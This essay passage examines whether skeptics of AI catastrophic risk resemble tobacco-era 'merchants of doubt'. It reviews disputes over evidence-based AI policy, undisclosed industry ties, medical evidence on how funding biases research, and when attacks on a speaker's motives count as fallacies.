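To support that complaint, Tegmark would have to show that AI companies pushed privacy and jobs onto the agenda to displace discussion of extinction risk. In the interview he named no lobbyist and cited no document. Governments also had their own reasons to widen the agenda, since AI was already causing harm through bias, as Tegmark agreed. Frontier companies signed safety commitments at the same summit, which suggests they were not denying the risks.

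Tegmark said that many technology executives were "freaking out" about losing control of AI, at least in private. If confirmed, this would matter a great deal, because the tobacco companies' documents revealed the same combination of private alarm and public reassurance. But he gave no names, and some executives had voiced the same fear in public. He also partly excused the executives, saying that a tobacco company would replace a head who came to feel that its business was wrong, so only governments could put safety first.

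### The attack on "evidence-based AI policy"

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in February 2025 by the AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, makes the fullest version of the charge. Evidence-based AI policy is the position that strong AI regulation should wait for strong evidence of the risks it addresses. The researchers admit that nobody wants to be against evidence, but they object that companies hold much of it and that some harms are hard to measure, so a government that waits for proof may never get it.

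People who make the charge have cited statements by a wide range of people. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to reject SB 1047, a bill that would have set safety rules for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and said that any approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science." Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until researchers understood the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless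 because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research center, said there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI systems. Unlike the other examples, his claim has nothing to do with mass death or loss of control.

Casper and colleagues argued that industries followed a "Deny and Delay Playbook" in the disputes Oreskes and Conway had studied. To show how familiar the AI debate sounds, they printed three statements with the subjects blacked out and asked readers to guess which came from recent commentators on AI and which from merchants of doubt. One speaker opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence." Another worried about a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks." A third thought the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time."

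The first came from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965. The second came from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues. The third came from Fred Singer, a physicist Oreskes and Conway wrote about, who was arguing against climate action in 1990.

The quotations are hard to tell apart, but anyone who thinks the evidence for a risk is weak will say so in roughly these words, regardless of whether he is honest or right. The doctor's statement was a bad one in 1965 because of the state of the evidence on smoking, which the Surgeon General had summarized the year before. By blacking out the subject, the quiz removes the information a reader would need to judge each statement. The only speakers on AI in the quiz are elected officials, and Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that a company was behind the officials' letter.

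Casper and colleagues' sharpest accusation concerned *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers. The article said that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy," the risks in question should meet "a high evidentiary standard." Five of the researchers had for-profit affiliations that the article left out. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and the other four were company cofounders: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale), and Gaël Varoquaux (Probabl). Casper and colleagues wrote that future regulation might affect each of these companies. They called the ties "conveniently hidden" and said the article failed to meet standards for ethical disclosure.

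By the time they wrote, the article did carry a disclaimer, added in October 2024, that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving only their personal views. It did not identify those authors or their affiliations, so a legislator could not have learned from it that one author helped run AI research at Meta.

Casper and colleagues had a good case on disclosure, because the article gave advice on regulation and some of the people giving it had money or a job at stake. But "conveniently hidden" also implies a purpose, and they offered no evidence of one. The roles were public knowledge, much as Fisher's tobacco consultancy was when his pamphlet left it out. The omission may simply reflect the academic habit of listing only a university.

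The omission also does not show that the ties produced the opinion. Casper and colleagues accused none of the other 12 authors of hiding a tie, and those 12 signed the same text. The article also called for a registry, outside testing, incident reporting and monitoring, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would hardly want. Casper and colleagues noted that the article gave regulators no specific role in these measures. They also found its four "milestones" too vague to be useful. The milestones included a blueprint of possible policies and a taxonomy of risks, but researchers had already built a large database of AI risks, and it was unclear what more a taxonomy would have to contain. Casper and colleagues worried that people could misuse such vague goals to stall legislation. That is a fair worry about the article's effect, but it is little evidence of its authors' motives.

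Casper and colleagues included caveats that are worth repeating when their paper is cited. They called the supporters of evidence-based policy diverse, said that they often disagree with each other, and warned readers against "jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context." They also conceded that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may build or release, but denied that it was a reason to postpone rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register models or report accidents. The 17 had asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy. On a generous reading of that phrase, the two groups wanted much the same thing.

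### Oreskes on "science-based" regulation

A month later Oreskes herself discussed AI on *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast produced by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. The episode, *Weaponizing Uncertainty* (2025), is subtitled "How Tech is Recycling Big Tobacco's Playbook." Despite the title, Oreskes did not accuse AI skeptics of being merchants of doubt, and she named no skeptic of AI catastrophic risk.

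Oreskes came closest to making the charge when she answered a leading question. One of the hosts said that after employees left OpenAI with safety concerns, the company had spoken of a "science-based approach" to risk, which he took as a way to make its critics sound like science fiction fans. Oreskes said such phrases made her a little nervous because they could be an excuse to put off regulation. But she said she would first need to know who was using the phrase and what they meant by it.

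She was much firmer about lobbying. She called the way parts of the AI industry were resisting regulation "really scary and really bad," and compared AI to the chemical industry, where DuPont had long known that some of its products might be harmful. She did not say that AI companies were concealing similar knowledge, and openly resisting regulation is ordinary lobbying.

Oreskes also described what had made her and Conway suspicious of the physicists they studied, and her account is useful for checking the accusations about AI. The men strayed outside their fields and raised their doubts in *The Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes*, where scientists do not normally settle technical disputes. In their private papers, she said, they worried about freedom and did not debate how strong the evidence on smoking was.

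Few of the AI cases look like that. Pinker was also speaking outside his field, but most of the skeptics whom Casper and colleagues quoted on catastrophic risk are computer scientists or politicians. Both sides of the AI debate routinely argue in newspapers and open letters, so doing so does not distinguish the skeptics. Nobody has produced private papers in which an AI skeptic admits that the technical argument is a cover for something else.

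Her own advice on AI was moderate. She recommended the approach of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which set dates for reviewing the evidence and let governments tighten or loosen the rules. She said governments should start with the least regulation they think will do the job and adjust it as they learn more. She suggested an AI safety commission that would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. (The Center for Humane Technology later noted that no federal agency has ever had such an expiry date, although some statutes have.) Some supporters of evidence-based policy could probably accept most of this.

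*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, April 2025) repeated much of the argument about bad evidence for a general audience. Hiscott wrote that AI companies "could adopt" the tobacco playbook, which is a claim about their incentives. Her main example of misconduct was a report that Meta had submitted a specially tuned model to a public benchmark, making its new models look better than they were. If true, this was misleading, but it exaggerated the models' abilities rather than hiding a danger. Hiscott also pointed out that the comparison is limited because some leaders of AI companies publicly emphasize the risks of their own products.

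Some of the industry's harshest critics think this limit is fatal to the charge. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* agrees that technology companies use the tobacco playbook in other fields. In a lawsuit over addictive design, for example, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence against their products was too weak. On AI, however, the article argues that executives follow a "radically new strategy" built on talk of existential risk rather than on manufactured doubt.

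### What the accused researchers wrote next

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to advise California on AI: Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented their advice the following June. Rishi Bommasani had also been the first author of the article that Casper and colleagues attacked. Of the five authors accused of hiding company ties, Li led the report with Chayes and Cuéllar, Liang was a senior adviser, and Stoica reviewed a draft.

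Two of the three main case studies in the report by Bommasani and colleagues are about the tobacco and energy industries' deception of the public, which would be an odd subject for merchants of doubt to choose. The report quotes the line "doubt is our product." It describes how cigarette makers lobbied for a single mild sentence of warning on each pack and fought a South Dakota bill that would have added a skull and crossbones. It also describes how an engineer warned an American Petroleum Institute task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt." Six months later, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks.

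They drew the lesson that governments should not depend on what companies choose to reveal. They recommended public disclosure of safety practices, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents, all of which Casper and colleagues had also asked for. They were uncertain about extreme risks, but wrote that if the people most worried about AI are right, the cost of doing nothing now is "extremely high." They cited Casper and colleagues' paper in support of policies that generate evidence.

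They did not accuse AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies. They wrote that they did not mean to suggest that frontier companies had the same motives as the firms in their case studies, and noted that many AI companies had published safety frameworks. They added that only time would tell whether the companies would live up to them.

The draft drew more than 60 submissions, mostly from universities, businesses and nonprofits. Some commenters objected even to this, arguing that AI companies publish safety reports, release models for others to inspect and invite outsiders to attack their systems, and so are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies were. This is the best direct reply to the tobacco comparison, though it defends the companies and not individual skeptics. Bommasani and colleagues reported the objection and kept both case studies.

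On July 31, 2025, the journal Science published a revised version of the original article with three more authors, including Chayes and Cuéllar. The revision added a warning that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, giving tobacco and fossil fuels as examples and citing Casper and colleagues. It said that policymakers "should not remain idle" when evidence is limited, and recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

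This version has a proper list of interests. It covers three of the five people Casper and colleagues had named: Li at World Labs, Stoica as executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale, and Liang at Together AI and three other companies. It also includes company ties for four original authors they had not named. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time for Meta, Yejin Choi consulted for Nvidia, Sanmi Koyejo had cofounded the start-up Virtue AI, and Dawn Song had founded Oasis Labs and was also at Virtue AI. Some of these ties may have begun after the first article appeared. The list omits Varoquaux's company and Pineau, who had left Meta by then.

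The new list suggests that Casper and colleagues were right to complain and may even have undercounted the ties. It also weakens the suspicion that those ties were shaping the argument, because the group, with its interests largely disclosed, asked for more regulation of AI companies than it had before. The criticism may have prompted this change, but the two sides were already in contact. Casper and colleagues thank both Bommasani and Song in their paper for discussions.

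### The accused, sorted by their ties

A tie is a job, shareholding, investment, grant or consultancy that links a speaker to an interested party. The people accused have very different ties, and some have none that anyone has pointed out.

| Tie | Who | What critics have shown | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee or executive | Schmidt, Pineau, LeCun while at Meta | A job at a company with a stake in regulation | That the employer shaped the opinion |
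| Founder | Zuckerberg, Li, Liang, Stoica, Varoquaux, LeCun since leaving Meta | A company that rules might affect, undisclosed in four cases | That the omission was deliberate |
| Investor | Casado, Andreessen | A direct financial interest | That they privately accept the risk |
| Grant-holder | AI faculty as a group | That company money is common | That any named skeptic changed his view for it |
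| No known tie | Pinker, Narayanan, Kapoor | Arguments that may be mistaken | Any motive other than belief |

The investors have the most obvious financial interest. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, and regulation could cost it a great deal. But the firm's business is public, and readers can check his argument about marginal risk for themselves. Marc Andreessen, who cofounded the firm, was blunter in a 2023 essay. He dismissed as superstition the idea that AI would decide to kill people, and argued that some executives wanted regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Both men openly oppose new rules, and their critics have not shown that either disputes the risk in bad faith.

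Critics nearly always accuse grant-holders as a group. Casper and colleagues and Hiscott both cite Abdalla and Abdalla's finding that most of the computer science faculty they studied had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. This finding does not show whether a particular professor is sincere, and professors who warn of catastrophe may have taken money from the same companies.

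Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest example of skeptics who do not fit the charge. Casper and colleagues quoted them alongside an investor and two sets of politicians but did not allege that they had ties to any company. Both have also worked against the companies' interests. They helped write a proposal for a legal "safe harbor" to protect outside researchers who test AI systems, and Kapoor coauthored an article accusing companies of implicitly threatening to ban people who expose safety flaws. The tobacco industry would have had little use for scholars who wanted outsiders to have more access to its laboratories. Their reply to the demand for early action is an argument about method, which may be wrong. They say that with no past catastrophes to learn from, a probability of doom is a guess, and governments should not base costly policies on guesses.

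### Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun is probably the best-known scientist among the skeptics. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity, but LeCun does not believe it. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI laboratory and later became its chief AI scientist. He left around the end of 2025 to found his own company, AMI Labs.

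In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defended AI companies against the suspicion that their warnings are a ploy. He cited Hinton and Bengio as independent experts who are worried. He addressed LeCun in a single parenthesis, writing that the third of the "godfathers" runs a $3 billion AI company "and says he isn't worried."

Alexander did not call LeCun dishonest, but the joke works only if the reader assumes the $3 billion explains why LeCun isn't worried. Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander rejects that kind of reasoning. One of his main reasons for thinking company leaders who warn of disaster are sincere is that they gave the same warnings before they had companies.

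AMI Labs cannot have caused LeCun to reject the idea that AI will want to take over, because he did so in print in 2019, years before he founded the company. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans and other animals evolved a drive to survive and dominate, but that intelligence does not bring that drive with it, and machines did not evolve.

The test is less useful for Meta, because LeCun already worked there when he wrote the essay and during most of the public argument about superintelligence. Meta had an obvious interest in employing a famous scientist who thought AI was safe. LeCun's opinion did not change after he left, but this is only weak evidence that he had not been speaking for his employer, because he went straight from one financial interest to another.

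The content of his views is somewhat better evidence. LeCun has said for years that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. This was an inconvenient message for Meta, his employer at the time, which was spending heavily on such models. He still holds this view at AMI Labs, where it is more convenient because the company is betting on a different approach.

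LeCun has publicly replied to those who warn of catastrophe by questioning their interests in turn. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He was then a senior employee of Meta, which was competing with all three by giving its models away, and strict rules on releasing models would have hurt Meta more than them. His accusation may have been sincere as well as useful to Meta. To show that it was insincere, a critic would need something like the Exxon memos, such as a message in which LeCun told colleagues that he took the danger seriously, and nobody has published one.

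## What industry funding does to research conclusions

Most of the evidence about how money affects scientific conclusions comes from medicine, where many studies address nearly the same question and most list their sponsors. It shows a funding effect, meaning that sponsored research tends to reach conclusions that favor its sponsor. People who accuse AI skeptics often assume that company money has the same effect on opinions about AI catastrophic risk, but no one appears to have shown that it does.

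### Reviews, trials and opinion pieces

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. The articles reviewed much the same research but disagreed about whether passive smoking was harmful. Barnes and Bero expected the reviews that found no harm to be lower in quality, not peer reviewed, and written by people with tobacco industry ties. They tested these explanations together in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

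In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero reports that the odds of a review calling passive smoking harmless were 88 times as high if it had industry backing. The true figure could be anywhere from 16 to 477, but even 16 is very large. At 88 times the odds, if one in ten independent reviews found no harm, about nine in ten industry-backed reviews would. Industry backing was the only factor that clearly mattered, though the estimate for review quality was too imprecise to rule out an effect. Bero's own grants came from the American Cancer Society and a California program on tobacco-related disease, so she also had a tie to one side of the dispute.

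Tobacco is an extreme case. The effect is smaller for drugs and medical devices, but far more research supports it. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh, Bero and colleagues last updated in 2017, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio of 1.27 means the sponsored studies had the outcome 27 percent more often.

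| Outcome | Papers pooled | Sponsored studies compared with others (95% confidence interval) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | Moderate |
| Results on harms favor the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | Very low |
| Overall conclusions favor the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | Not stated |

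The reviewers also checked for common faults, such as randomizing poorly, losing patients during the study and reporting outcomes selectively. The sponsored studies were no worse on any of these, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the bias came from something the standard checks miss.

It also said that sponsorship "leads to" favorable results, which is more than this kind of comparison can prove. Companies choose what to test, and if they mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, those trials will succeed more often without anyone distorting the science. That explanation works less well for the last row of the table, which shows that sponsored papers more often had conclusions that their own data did not support.

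A newer count, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covered only trials with some industry funding. Results favored the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders.

Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller benefits than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of cholesterol drugs and found larger benefits in the independent ones. One plausible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for human trials, and loses money if those studies overstate the drug's benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored papers drew conclusions in the drug's favor, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, although a difference of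 that size could be due to chance.

AI skeptics mostly publish arguments, so the nearest medical parallel is probably the opinion piece. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* examined letters, editorials and similar articles about a drug that helps people quit smoking. Of the 80 pieces with industry funding or an author with a conflict of interest, 67 were positive about the drug's role, compared with 55 of the other 141. This gap is much wider than the one Cochrane found in trials, perhaps because opinion pieces leave more room for judgment. But drug companies may also seek out doctors who already like their products, and this study cannot separate the two explanations.

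### Five ways money can tilt research

**Choice of question.** A sponsor can fund research on questions whose answers won't hurt it. Three American tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Over the next five years it gave $11.2 million to projects that a science advisory board had reviewed, and 70 percent of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives picked a second set of projects. Almost two-thirds of these concerned secondhand smoke, but most projects in the set measured people's exposure rather than health effects. Bero suspects that the companies wanted data to support their claim that exposure was too low to matter. The scientists need not have been dishonest, as with the cigarette makers' earlier grants.

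Designing a study means deciding whom to study, for how long, and how strong a result must be to count. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules that Meta's researchers used in different studies. In one on well-being, they counted a benefit as significant if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10 percent of the time. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 election, leaving the platform appeared to cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. Chance alone would produce a result that strong 1.5 percent of the time, or 7.6 percent after a correction for the many comparisons in the study. The researchers treated the effect as not significant, although even the corrected figure would have met the 10 percent threshold used in the well-being study.

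Both rules have respectable defenders, and correcting for many comparisons is usually good practice, so researchers could have chosen either one without cheating. The company still benefits if researchers tend to apply lenient rules when testing for benefits and strict rules when testing for harms. Some design choices are harder to excuse. For one study, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, chose where researchers would measure smoke levels.

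**Withheld results.** In 1970 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany. Scientists there found that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Executives in the United States decided what to release. They left the toxicity research unpublished but allowed publication of a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea. This selection could mislead people without any of the laboratory's scientists saying anything false. A company is dishonest if it publicly denies a harm while holding such results.

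Dropping inconvenient data from a published paper is worse. Tobacco companies secretly managed a study in Japan meant to undermine the leading research on smokers' wives. One of the Japanese investigators, E. Yano, had kept the original data and later showed that using all of it changed the published conclusion.

**Choice of whom to fund.** Suppose that 100 honest researchers study a product and each publish one paper a year, and that half of them prefer a method that tends to miss the product's harms. A company gives that half enough money to publish three papers a year each. The literature now gains 150 reassuring papers a year and 50 worrying ones, although no researcher has changed their views or methods. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, it happened in heart research, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended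 to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Those scientists often became prominent because of the funding. Industrial selection can happen even when the researchers are honest, and the sponsor may sincerely think it is backing the best people.

**Self-censorship.** Someone who depends on a company for money or data may avoid a subject without being told to. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will adjust their proposals to suit the funder, even if the funder never asks. Researchers who study social media also need the platforms' data, and X told some of them to delete what they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. The evidence for this mechanism is the weakest of the five, because no one can examine papers that were never written. Publishing a milder conclusion than one believes is at least a little dishonest, though avoiding a topic is not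 lying.

Sponsors can also influence a text directly. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* concerns a tobacco-funded article whose conclusions changed. The paper rejects the common defense that academic authors have the final say over what they publish.

### How many AI researchers have company ties

The best-known count of company ties in AI comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, whose data end in April 2020. They listed 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Using personal websites and published CVs, they checked whether each professor had won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, whether one of those companies had paid for any of the professor's graduate or postdoctoral training, and whether the professor had ever worked for one, including as an intern,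 consultant or visiting researcher. They coded each of the three ties as yes, no or unknown.

"Unknown" meant that a professor had not published enough information to tell. The headline percentages leave those people out.

| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Any of the three ties, where known | Any of the three ties, counting unknowns as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science (267) | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
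| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 (49) | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 84 percent figure leaves out professors whose status could not be determined. Among all 267 professors, the share with a tie could be anywhere from 47 percent, if none of the unknowns had one, to 91 percent, if they all did. The coding probably pushes the 84 percent figure upward, because a single known tie was enough for a "yes" while a "no" required information on all three questions. Professors with awards may also be more likely to post a CV, which would raise the figure further.

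Companies were no more likely to fund AI ethicists directly than AI professors in general. Among all professors who worked on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding (58 percent) had received company money directly, the same share as among ethicists. The 97 percent figure counts ethicists with any tie, which could be one summer internship long ago. Abdalla and Abdalla say that they are not questioning anyone's integrity, and that their figures do not apply to academics in general because companies concentrate their money on elite universities. They also found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present financial tie.

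These numbers predate ChatGPT, and the list of companies includes OpenAI but not Anthropic, which did not exist yet. Newer studies count papers instead of professors, so they cannot show whether the share of professors with ties has risen. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) studied papers on how computers process language, the field that produced chatbots. They found an industry-affiliated author on 27.65 percent of the papers over the whole period and on more than a third in 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies had funded about 10 percent of papers at the top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, and that this share fell slightly after 2020. Counting acknowledged funding misses past jobs, internships and personal awards, so it gives a far lower figure than Abdalla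 and Abdalla's.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) offers a more thorough count, covering 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49 percent had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20 percent of the papers revealed such a tie. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one that the journals' rules covered. When omissions are this common, a missing disclosure, like those in the 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, is weak evidence that someone meant to hide something.

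Papers with company ties were also unusually common in research on why users share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies wanted to shift blame from their products to their users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the ties had changed what researchers studied or whether companies had picked researchers whose interests already suited them. They also did not test whether papers with and without ties reached different conclusions on the same subject.

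### What businesses cite when they write to regulators

Companies can also send research directly to regulators. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the risks of secondhand smoke, tobacco companies submitted so many comments that they probably delayed the report, in Bero's view. Legal scholars use the term "information capture" for the general tactic, in which a regulated industry gains control by supplying more technical material than officials can handle.

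Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of it in American AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). The study covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, excluding short submissions and form letters. The researchers used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

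Businesses cited fewer sources to the agencies than any other group except private individuals, and they mostly cited websites. Universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations each cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited more than three times as many legal sources as the firms did, so companies may leave some of that work to their associations.

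About half of the comments from businesses contained a self-citation, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Thirty-eight organizations, including businesses, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They add that citing so few sources conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Their business category is not limited to AI companies, so the firms that cited little may not be the ones that called for evidence. They also counted citations without examining their purpose, and a company may argue for delay as easily in a comment with many citations as in one with none. The proposals covered AI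 regulation in general, so the study provides little evidence about how companies treat catastrophic risk in particular.

### The missing comparison

None of these counts shows that company ties change what AI researchers believe about catastrophe.

AI researchers disagree about the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Comparing the answers of academic and industry researchers could be a first step toward learning whether company ties explain any of the disagreement. If working for a company made people play down the risk, we would expect industry researchers to give lower estimates.

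Such a comparison would leave much unresolved. "Industry" would include many firms besides the frontier companies. The academic group would include people with company grants or shares, which would hide part of any difference between the groups. People who fear AI may refuse company jobs, which would lower the level of concern measured in industry, or take them to work on safety, which would raise it. People may also answer an anonymous survey differently from how they would speak to a legislator.

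Any study of industry ties would also have to account for other reasons experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least worried. If company engineers and academics differ in how well they know those ideas, simply comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of knowledge with an effect of money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew its 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society, so its data might support a comparison by employer, but that comparison would have the same problem.

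A better study would ask researchers for anonymous estimates of the same risk by the same date and record their jobs, shares and grants, with amounts and starting dates. It would include money from donors who want more attention to catastrophe, since that could bias people in the other direction. It would follow the researchers for several years. If those who later took company money were already less worried than their peers, either the companies chose them or they chose the companies. If their estimates fell only afterward, the money or the new surroundings probably had some influence. Comparing people who won company grants with applicants who narrowly missed them would help rule out other causes, because both groups wanted the money and had proposals of similar quality.

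Finally, the study would compare each researcher's anonymous estimate with their public statements, under strict confidentiality rules. A sincerely unworried researcher would give much the same answer in both. One who privately puts the risk at 20 percent but publicly calls it science fiction would fit the charge far better than someone accused only on the basis of a grant.

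## Whether a financial tie is a reason to discount a skeptic

Suppose that someone ran the missing study of AI researchers and found that company money does make people play down AI catastrophic risk. A listener would still have to decide what to do on hearing a particular skeptic with a tie. People who make the charge often treat the answer as obvious. Written out, their reasoning goes like this:

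1. The skeptic has a tie to a company or investor that profits from AI.
2. Ties of this kind bias what people say.
3. So the skeptic's word deserves less weight.
4. So the skeptic's doubts can be dismissed.

Saying that a skeptic's doubts should be "dismissed" can mean that listeners should set them aside and go on believing roughly what they believed before, or that listeners should take them to be wrong, and perhaps worry more because a company's scientist told them not to. The first three steps may justify setting the doubts aside, but they almost never justify thinking them wrong.

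### From a tie to a bias

The argument doesn't apply to skeptics with no known financial tie, such as Narayanan and Kapoor. For skeptics with ties, the claim that ties bias people is about averages and may not hold for a particular person. The medical evidence also leaves it unclear how much companies change researchers' minds and how much they pick researchers who already agree with them.

That uncertainty matters more for deciding whether to blame the researcher than for deciding how much to believe them. A company might never pressure its staff but hire only researchers who already think AI is safe. They would all be sincere, but the public would hear the same reassurance from them whether or not AI was dangerous, because the company could find some unworried researchers to hire in either case. Their reassurance would therefore be weak evidence, and a listener can give less weight to a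 company scientist's word for this reason without thinking any worse of the scientist.

### When an attack on motive is a fallacy

Logic textbooks call rejecting a view because of who holds it the ad hominem fallacy. The charge against AI skeptics resembles the circumstantial version, which Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes as attributing an opponent's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners who produce studies showing that their pollution is within the law. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies could still be sound.

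The genetic fallacy is broader. People commit it when they judge a belief by where it came from and ignore the reasons for it. Someone would be making this mistake if they rejected the idea that AI will lack a drive for power just because a scientist at Facebook had argued for it, even if they never criticized the scientist.

Both fallacies are mistakes about whether a claim is true. A speaker's shares in a company don't affect how dangerous AI is. But listeners often can't check the claim themselves and have to decide whom to trust, and a speaker's interests may be relevant to that decision.

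The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career studying when ad hominem arguments are legitimate and when they are fallacious. In *Personal attack in argumentation*, Walton (2012) holds that they are not always fallacious, because a person's motives and conduct sometimes bear on the issue, though he considers them inherently dangerous. Scientific American, describing another of his books, reports his view that they can be legitimate when they relate to the point under discussion.

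An earlier paper, Krabbe and Walton's *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993), shows what he had in mind. In its example, Wilma tells Bob that reports about acid rain are greatly exaggerated and that fixing the problem would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. If Wilma had not mentioned this, Krabbe and Walton think Bob has made a valuable contribution, because he has given listeners a reason not to take her argument at face value, and it is now up to her to offer something better than her word.

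But Bob's remark is easy to overrate, because anyone in Wilma's position is open to attack whatever she says. If Wilma had said instead that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could have asked why she was helping to cause it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out to them. A scientist at a frontier AI company faces the same dilemma. If he doubts the risk, critics can say he is protecting the business, and if he warns about it, they can ask why he is building the technology.

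Krabbe and Walton propose that the attack should shift the burden of proof but not end the discussion. Wilma could admit that people would expect her opinion from a coal company director, then cite an independent agency that reached the same conclusion, and Bob would have to listen. They contrast this with "poisoning the well," in which a critic says that someone's allegiance prevents him from ever judging the matter objectively. They consider this move always fallacious in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement by argument. A clear example would be saying that nobody who works for an AI company can be believed about AI risk.

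The accusation of bias can therefore justify the third step, giving the skeptic less weight, but an accuser who uses it to take the fourth step without hearing the skeptic's reply commits the fallacy of poisoning the well.

Some people also make the opposite argument, that a belief is probably true because the person who holds it is trustworthy. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* notes that some definitions of ad hominem include this argument, and that it can be relevant when evaluating testimony. Anyone who gives Geoffrey Hinton's warnings extra weight because he no longer works for Google is making this argument, and can't consistently insist that a skeptic's job is irrelevant.

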